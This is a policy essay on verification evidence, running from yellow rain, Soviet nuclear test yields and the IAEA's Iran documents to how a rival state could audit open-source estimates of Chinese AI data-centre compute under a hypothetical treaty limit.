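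The United States had not withdrawn the accusation by 2001, when Tucker wrote that three of the analysts behind it still stood by their conclusion. He leaves open whether someone used another chemical. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used anything beyond riot-control agents. The evidence strongly supports them on the yellow material. Ruling out every other chemical is harder because no neutral investigator examined the sites, but nobody ever recovered an authenticated chemical munition.

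### A formula fitted in Nevada

In the same series of reports to Congress that repeated the yellow rain charge, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The two countries had signed it in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017).

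American analysts estimated the size, or yield, of a Soviet test from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. They used a relation of this form:

m = a + b log₁₀Y

Here m is the magnitude of the seismic waves and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant b describes how quickly magnitude grows with yield, and a depends largely on the rock at the test site and deep beneath it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, explain that American scientists could estimate these constants accurately for Nevada because the government had declassified enough yields there. To estimate the yield of another test, an analyst rearranges the formula:

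Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy in P waves, the fast seismic waves from which analysts measured magnitude. The colder rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who uses Nevada's value for the constant a in the magnitude-yield formula will overestimate the bomb's yield.

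If the difference is 0.35 magnitude units and b is 0.75, the estimate will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.35 / 0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons, and any test above about 51 kilotons would seem to break the treaty.

American analysts knew that the sites differed and applied a correction, so the argument was mostly about how large the correction should be. When b is 0.75, each tenth of a magnitude unit changes the yield by 36%. If the right correction was 0.35 and an analyst used 0.25, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear to be about 204 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh blame the accusations of cheating on a failure to account properly for the differences between the sites.

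Comparing two tests at the same site is easier, because a cancels out:

Y₁ / Y₂ = 10^((m₁ − m₂) / b)

A distant observer can therefore work out that one explosion was twice as large as another without knowing either yield. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) combined three kinds of seismic measurement to improve such comparisons for Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union carried out its larger tests. But the treaty set an absolute limit, so checking compliance still required establishing the value of a.

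Seismologists could estimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet help by using surface waves, which are less affected by the hot rock deep underground. With this method, the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a government that tested up to the limit. The clustering alone does not prove compliance, since seven tests of 200 kilotons would cluster just as closely, but it would be odd for a cheating government to keep so strictly to a higher limit of its own.

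### Letting the other side measure

An analyst who has a value for b can calculate a from one Soviet explosion of known yield. The negotiators foresaw this in 1974, and the treaty's original protocol required each country to disclose the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only when they exchanged ratification documents. The United States delayed ratification partly because it doubted that it could verify the treaty, so it did not receive the data that would have made verification easier.

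A declared yield alone could also have misled American analysts. If the Soviet Union had declared 100 kilotons for a calibration test that was really 150, they would have set the constant *a* too high and underestimated every later test at that site by a third. A test of 225 kilotons would have appeared to be exactly 150.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with this by letting each side take its own measurements. American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk in September. One method used a cable in a hole close to the explosive. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly it shortened, which let the scientists calculate the yield. Both sides also recorded the explosions on seismometers and exchanged data on earlier tests.

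American analysts now had both the yield of a Soviet test, measured by their own colleagues, and the magnitude recorded at distant stations. They could use the two figures to correct their yield estimates for earlier and later tests in similar rock. The figures were less useful for the other Soviet test site, in the Arctic, where the geology was different. Epoch AI's cooling model may likewise be less useful in Inner Mongolia.

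In June 1990, the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements of larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December. There is a good argument that politics mattered more than the experiment in bringing this about. Scientists had published evidence of the geological error before 1988, and the accusations had continued. The important change was that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was willing to let American scientists bring their instruments to a nuclear test site, and both governments wanted arms control agreements. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the treaty came into force, so the Americans never used their right to measure one under it.

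This argument explains the timing well. A more accurate value of *a* cannot determine how much uncertainty a government should accept, so a government that wanted to doubt the Soviet Union could always have asked for a smaller margin of error. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, treated the accuracy of yield estimates as a technical question that informed a political debate about whether the treaty was verifiable.

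Political goodwill could not establish the value of *a* either. Without a measured explosion, a friendlier American government could have dropped the accusation, but a later one could have revived it using the same seismic records.

### Documents that Iran could not copy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. In November 2011, it added a long annex to one of its regular reports on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), setting out evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might have continued.

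Much of the IAEA's evidence on Iran came from the "alleged studies documentation", more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings provided by one member state. IAEA staff met officials from that state several times to ask about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten states provided other information, including financial and travel records. The inspectors added satellite images, open-source research, information from Iran and interviews with people who had been involved.

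The IAEA judged this information to be "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources and was consistent about technical details, people, organisations and dates. But a careful forger would also try to make the documents consistent, so consistency is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Outside readers could not check whether they were. Most of the states were unnamed, and several could have relied on the same informant, as American agencies did with Curveball.

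In one example, a member state described a large 2003 experiment with a system for setting off explosives. The system's dimensions matched those of a missile payload in the alleged studies. It is unclear from the annex whether the same state supplied both sets of information. If it did, the match would be much weaker evidence.

Other claims had better support. The IAEA confirmed through three separate routes, including an interview with him, that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. It also said it understood Iran's activities after 2003 less well because it had less information about them. The phrase "overall, credible" covers both this well-supported claim and the weaker ones, so a reader must read the annex to tell them apart.

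Iran had already responded to the alleged studies in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. It acknowledged that some of the people, places and organisations were real, but focused on defects in the documents' form and format and dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, a statement of Iran's position, complained that Iran could see only electronic versions of the documents because the United States would not let the Agency hand over copies.

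Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the Agency, largely confirmed this complaint. In his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, he said that the Agency had received much of the information only electronically and was not authorised to give Iran copies. In another statement to the board, he called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the Agency share them.

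Those states may have had good reasons to refuse, because a document can reveal who copied it, but the refusal limited what Iran could test. Someone viewing a document on a screen can check whether a name is right or a date is impossible. An examiner would want the original file or the paper to find out whether a signature was copied from another letter. The Agency could ask the supplying state for the results of its forensic tests, but that is not the same as repeating them.

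Iran could have provided evidence that nobody else had. ElBaradei asked it to say which parts of the documents were correct and which were fabricated, and to support its answer with records and access to people. The request was reasonable, since Iran could have answered much of it without copies of the documents. Iran had made physical checks harder by completely clearing Lavisan-Shian, a suspected site in Tehran, by early 2004. It said it did this to return the land to the city.

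Iran and the IAEA made some progress in their argument over detonators without settling whether the documents were genuine. Iran told the IAEA in 2008 that it had developed fast detonators for civilian and conventional military purposes, and that it could fire two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other. The Agency accepted that such uses existed, "albeit few", but objected that Iran had not explained its own need for the detonators. Both sides therefore agreed that the detonators existed but disagreed about what they were for. Records from a mining project, for example, would have helped more with that question than another forensic test of the documents.

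The matter ended with a political agreement, the nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015. That December, the Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterwards, but had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Its board then closed the issue, although Iran still denied having had a weapons programme and the two sides had never jointly tested the disputed documents.

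### What others could check

The kind of evidence a government shares determines which part of a finding other people can test:

| What others receive | What they can do | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a physical sample | Repeat the analysis and look for something the first laboratory missed | The account of where it came from and who handled it |
| A calibration test they can measure themselves | Correct their own estimates for many other tests | That the other tests took place in similar rock |
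| A view of documents, without copies | Compare the contents with what they already know | That the documents are genuine and their sources independent |

Outsiders can also check claims based on samples and seismic waves. University scientists could examine yellow spots, and anyone with good seismic records could estimate the yield of a Soviet nuclear test. In Iran's case, outsiders could not see the documents, so they mostly had to decide whether to trust the Agency's judgement. Independent checking matters because an accuser often has more need to persuade other governments than to persuade the accused, which already knows what it did.

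A government may still have to speak before others can check its evidence. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the yellow rain accusation by arguing that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. Tucker suggests that a government should need less evidence to express concern or request an inspection than to ask others to impose sanctions. He adds that any remaining uncertainty should come from the limits of careful work, not from sloppy collection or analysis.

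The United States did not follow that advice in August 1998, when it destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. The physical evidence it made public was one soil sample that reportedly contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. As with the Cambodian leaf 17 years earlier, no independent laboratory had confirmed the result, and this time there were no control samples.

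## What a rival state would need to audit a compute estimate

Anyone with sharp enough satellite images can count the cooling towers at Horinger, so a rival government would mostly dispute the assumptions used to convert that count into computing capacity. It could check Epoch AI's figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents in four ways, ranging from an afternoon's work to a check that would probably need a treaty.

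### Four checks

The easiest check is to repeat the arithmetic, applying the analysts' formulas to their inputs to see whether the total matches. The rival needs the unrounded inputs and the exact version of the spreadsheet or code behind the published figure. This check catches slips such as counting a building twice, but it can't show that any input is right. Epoch AI's Horinger entry does fairly well on this check because it links to the calculations.

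Looking at the site again is harder. A government with its own satellites doesn't have to trust a commercial image, but it needs to know what the first analysts looked at: the outline of each building, the time of each image, the satellite that took it, and the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI finds that images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less help in counting fans. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite show little more than cleared land and new buildings. The type of camera also matters, because one that records all its colours at once would not show coloured smears on a turning fan.

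Someone trying to buy the Horinger evidence might not know which picture to order. Epoch AI's timeline dates the observation that Building 5 was operating to 18 August 2026, but the top of the same page dates the latest of seven high-resolution images to 20 August. The dates may differ for a simple reason; for example, one could be the day the satellite took the picture and the other the day the seller delivered it. The seller's image number would identify the right picture.

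Some of this evidence also disappears. The rival can still count the towers next year, but to check the claim that the building was running last August, it would have to rely on an archived image showing whether the fans were turning.

The rival can also replace the analysts' assumptions with its own, but it needs a list of parameters it can change individually and a note of which ones must change together. If it thinks the racks contain a different chip, for example, it has to change both the chip's speed and its power use. A government that knows the true occupancy rate from a secret source can run the code privately with that rate to see how much the total changes and whether the disagreement matters.

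The most demanding check is to test the method on sites whose true capacity is known. The rival would need a version of the method that the analysts fixed before they saw the true capacities, a list of the sites they used to tune it, and the results for every site they tried, including those where the estimate was badly wrong. Without this check, a rival can repeat the arithmetic, recount the towers and accept the assumptions, but still reproduce an error in the method, such as the wrong cooling formula at Fairwater.

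Epoch knew the true cooling capacity of only two sites, so its two successes are weak evidence of how often the method works. If its 80% ranges actually contained the truth only half the time, it would still get both sites right a quarter of the time. A test on just ten new sites could expose such serious overconfidence, because the method would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time.

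### What goes in the file

The audit file needs nine items. The examples are for Horinger, and some of them describe records that Epoch has not published.

| Item | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Exact claim, date and unit | On 18 August 2026, three operating buildings had a peak capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, counted in 8-bit operations without sparsity (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000) |
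| Sources and access terms | The seller, number and date of each image; who may buy it and whether they may share it; saved copies of web pages |
| Parameters | The value, range and origin of each assumption, such as the 76% occupancy rate |
| Code | The version that produced the figure, with instructions for running it |
| Shared dependencies | Which inputs come from the same image, company or dataset |
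| Rejected explanations | Equipment tests; fans run to deceive satellites; why the analysts left out the North zone |
| Review and dissent | Who recounted the towers, whether they had seen the first count, and any objection that remains |
| Revision history | Every earlier total, the date it changed and the reason |
| Evidence that would overturn the finding | A cold building in an infrared image; delivery records for a different chip |

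The access terms should state whether a document can be downloaded by anyone, must be bought, or can be requested only by a resident of the country. Otherwise, the rival could argue for months before discovering that it could never have obtained the document.

On its Horinger page, Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion. It calculates cost by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, which for 170 MW gives about $6.5 billion. The cost estimate therefore depends on the same cooling towers as the 81,000 figure and isn't separate evidence of the site's size. Without the dependency map, it would be easy for an analyst to count a newspaper report of a "$6.4 billion data centre" as corroboration. The map can prevent this by showing that both figures rely on the same evidence.

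The revision history matters because Epoch updates the entry in place. A government that disputed the November figure in March might find a different one on the page.

### Why the unit comes first

Chinese officials report national computing capacity in exaflops, each of which is 10¹⁸ operations a second. A vice minister of industry put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported the same total with its precision, as 1.88 million petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. (A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop.)

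To convert this, a checker needs the H100's speed in the same arithmetic. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give about 2,026 petaflops for 2,048 H100s, or 0.989 each. So:

1,882,000 / 0.989 ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

Someone who missed the "16-bit" and divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, 1.979 petaflops, would get about 951,000 chips. Two governments' estimates from the same announcement could therefore differ by almost a million chips.

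Even the correct conversion assumes that every chip in the total runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, as an H100 does. It also assumes that the ministry did not use manufacturers' figures with sparsity. If it did, the answer could halve again.

Later announcements often don't state the numerical precision. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) gives that total for the end of June 2026 and reports growth of 177% in a year, which implies about 789 exaflops in June 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops for that month and labels them 16-bit, so the newer figure very probably uses the same unit. At that precision, 2,185 exaflops is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, from the Russian news agency Interfax, gives 2,592 exaflops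 for the end of September, or about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if the unit had not changed again.

The way China counts compute seems to have changed before. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites a ministry figure of 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, and the figure for mid-2025 is almost nine times as high. China did not expand its capacity that much in six months, so the two figures must differ in numerical precision or in what they count.

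Mistakes of this kind can produce alarming headlines. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic on a test program, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that it relies on voluntary submissions. The 6,000-fold gap therefore comes partly from a difference in units and partly from machines that nobody entered, neither of which is evidence of hidden data centres.

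A reader can make the same mistake when comparing two datasets that share some authors. Pilz and colleagues list xAI's original Colossus at 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second, and Epoch AI lists Horinger at 1.60 × 10²⁰. Horinger has about 40% of the capacity of Colossus in H100-equivalents. Dividing the two listed figures gives 80%, because the Colossus figure is in 16-bit operations and the Horinger figure is in 8-bit.

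### A limit of 100,000

Suppose a treaty banned any single site from operating more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger's estimate is below that limit but could be wrong, so a rival state would need to know how likely a breach is.

Assume again that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. If 80% of estimates fall within a factor f of the truth, then:

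σ = ln(f) / 1.28

chance of a breach = 1 − Φ(ln(limit / estimate) / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of an error on the logarithmic scale, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The 1.28 appears because 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre. For Horinger, ln(100,000 / 81,000) is 0.21. With f = 1.4, σ is 0.26 and the chance of a breach is about 21%. With f = 2, σ is 0.54 and the chance is about 35%.

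Epoch's factor of 1.4 covers only the estimate of power. Its published interval for computing capacity has roughly the width that a factor of 1.7 would give, which makes the chance about 31%. (The interval is lopsided, and using only its upper half gives about 27%.)

| Error factor (80% of estimates) | Chance of a breach | US term | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 21% | Unlikely | None; the nearest is "highly unlikely" |
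| 1.7 | 31% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2 | 35% | Unlikely | Unlikely |

An American official would read "unlikely" in all three cases, although the chance in the last is two-thirds higher than in the first. The 21% estimate falls in a gap in the British scale. If the error factor were 1.37 instead of 1.4, that estimate would drop just below 20% and the American term would become "very unlikely". If a treaty attached consequences to these words, both sides would have a reason to dispute the second decimal place of an error factor.

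The 21% figure also holds only if Building 5 is running. If the chance of that is 85%, as in the earlier invented example, the figure falls to about 18%, because without Building 5 the site would have only 41,000 H100-equivalents and would almost certainly comply.

A rival can dispute the error factor, the shape of the errors or the estimate itself. It helps to calculate in advance how far each input would have to move, on its own, to bring the estimate up to the limit:

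| Input | Value used | Value that gives 100,000 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power the cooling could support | 224 MW | about 277 MW | Tower count and Epoch's cooling model |
| Rack occupancy | 76% | about 94% | A report on the surrounding district |
| Power per chip, with overheads | 1.5 kW | about 1.2 kW | Mostly the design of an Nvidia server |
| Speed of a 910C relative to an H100 | 0.76 | about 0.94 | Huawei's disclosures |

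Huawei's chip is unlikely to be nearly a quarter faster than Huawei claims, so a rival would gain little by disputing that number. An occupancy of 94% is much more plausible for a flagship site. Two smaller changes together would also be enough. With the power per chip that Epoch's figures imply for VNET's data centre, Horinger's total is about 90,000, and an occupancy of 84% would then bring it to the limit.

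The date matters as much as any of these inputs. A local announcement suggested that Building 2 was structurally complete around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers, so the site's estimate passes the 100,000 limit on 22 December, reaching 104,000. The chance of a breach would then be 56% with the smaller error factor and 53% with the larger one. Because the estimate is now above the limit, greater uncertainty lowers the chance of a breach instead of raising it.

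A 21% chance is too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify asking to visit. A government that wanted to be 95% sure before accusing anyone would have to wait until the estimate reached about 154,000 with an error factor of 1.4, or 243,000 with a factor of 2. The larger the error, the further a state could exceed the limit before its rival was sure enough to accuse it.

### Objections to opening the file

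The most serious objection to disclosure is that it would help owners hide their sites. An owner who reads that analysts count cooling towers can try to cool the site without them. But Epoch has already published its general method, so keeping the Horinger file secret would hide little from Huawei. Concealment is also expensive at this scale, because a site near the limit must remove more than 150 MW of heat.

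Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, and that satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Maintenance would be the difficulty. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, and nobody can reseat a loose connector inside a sealed underwater capsule. Building the site would also attract attention, because it requires skills similar to those needed for the hulls of full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can make, and because the world has only around 60 cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely ways to cheat.

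An owner could also split the chips among small sites, and a limit on each site would encourage this. A perfect audit of Horinger would not reveal the split. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest site satellites can reliably find is about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

An image seller may forbid the buyer to share a picture, so the analysts can't always put it in the file. They can instead record the image number and their own measurements, and let the rival buy a copy or use its own satellite. But the rival can't buy a copy if the seller has withdrawn the image. For evidence that nobody can photograph again, such as the turning fans, it would be worth paying for a licence that lets the rival see the image.

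A government may also have secret corroboration that it can't show, perhaps from someone inside Huawei. Under ODNI's sourcing rules, a public assessment couldn't even describe such a source. The government should then publish the probability that the open evidence alone supports. If that is 21% and its private figure is 60%, it can use the secret source to decide where to look for evidence it can publish. Asking others to accept the 60% on trust would repeat the argument over Iran's documents.

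A government can reject an estimate however well it is documented. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, says that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". At the first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned from the risks of AI to American export controls, according to people who were there. A well-documented estimate of Horinger would not have changed that, but it might have more effect on other governments.

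The last objection is that the inspected state has the best data. China's National Data Administration reported that a national platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If Horinger is among them, officials in Beijing may be able to look up the occupancy rate that everyone else has to estimate from a district average. Those officials could release the rate only when it helped them. An outside analyst can reduce this advantage by stating in advance which data would change the estimate, so that others can at least see if the state refuses to provide them.

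### Who should see what

Analysts can publish some details of an estimate and withhold others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss how much to disclose about verification technology. Openness lets both sides test a method and trust it, but it also helps a cheat fool it. They suggest that the best approach may be to open some details to public scrutiny and keep others confidential, so that a cheat has to worry about both.

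The public version of a compute estimate could contain the claim, the unit, the formulas, the parameters with their ranges, and any dissent. The rival and a technical body could also see the licensed images and the exact counts for each building. The analysts could withhold the dates of future images and any new sign of activity they were testing. They should still record the new sign privately before using it, or a critic could reasonably suspect that they had invented it after seeing the result.

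A neutral body could hold the restricted part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would eventually inspect data centres, but only the largest clusters and with protection for trade secrets. Baker and colleagues expect inspected states to trust a third party more than a rival that might steal information. They note that such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Their compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A similar office could let foreign analysts recount towers from licensed images without taking copies home.

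The technical body would be most useful for calibration. Each government could open a few data centres to the other's inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1988. Before each visit, the analysts would deposit their estimate with the body. The inspectors would then count the chips, and the body would compare the two figures. If this reduced the error factor for Horinger from 1.4 to 1.1 and left the estimate at 81,000, the chance of a breach would fall from 21% to about 0.2%.

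The host shouldn't choose the sites, because it could offer the ones where it knows the method works badly. Interfax reported that at the end of September China had 52 intelligent computing sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A random draw from a list of such sites would be fairer, provided the list was complete.

Exchanging equal numbers of visits might favor the United States. Permits and company reports already reveal a good deal about American sites, so China would probably give away more with each site it opened. It would also show its chips to the government that restricts its access to better ones. The United States might have to open more sites than China, or offer something else.

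### What the proposals for AI agreements ask of open sources

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly rely on access to the chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use external devices to monitor data traffic and power, and the others use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open-source information less robust but useful supplements for finding hidden data centres, especially if inspectors can then visit them.

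That ranking makes sense for their purpose. They want to know what a data centre is computing, and nobody can tell a banned training run from a chatbot answering questions by looking at a picture of a cooling tower. Outside observation is more useful for a limit on capacity, because power and cooling set a rough ceiling on the number of chips. States can also use it before any agreement exists. Baker and colleagues think the layers that depend on chips and external devices can probably be circumvented until research has made substantial progress.

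Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but physical inspections can often take their place. An outside estimate could help inspectors decide which building to inspect.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance. They conclude that as a violation requires less computing, finding hidden capacity becomes intractable first, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain feasible. Their statement that Epoch had identified the sites of 15% of frontier AI chips is out of date. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The remainder isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024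 or later. But nobody could use the database to show that a whole country was within a national limit.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives observation from outside a firmer legal basis. It borrows Cold War language under which each party may use "national technical means", such as satellites and intercepted signals, and promises not to interfere with the other's. Blinding a satellite would clearly break that promise, but running fans in an empty building might not, so drafters who expect analysts to rely on fans as evidence would also need to ban deliberate deception. The draft also creates a technical body whose verification work would build on what each member's intelligence services already do. That body would be a good place to keep an audit file, particularly when a member's evidence was secret.

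### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to such an agreement, have begun to talk about AI, but not about verification. After their summit in Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him at some length but does not mention verification.

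Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which probably did not make Beijing more willing to discuss how many it has.

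Experts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might agree on when to notify each other of an incident, but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. There is also a practical obstacle, because neither government has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out. An audit of a data centre would need a similar combination, since the auditor would have to understand the cooling model and be authorised to discuss the satellite.

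Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts rather than a negotiation over concessions. Units would be a good subject for these meetings. The experts could agree on whether an exaflop in an official total means 16-bit or 8-bit operations, and whether it includes sparsity, without either side revealing where its chips are.
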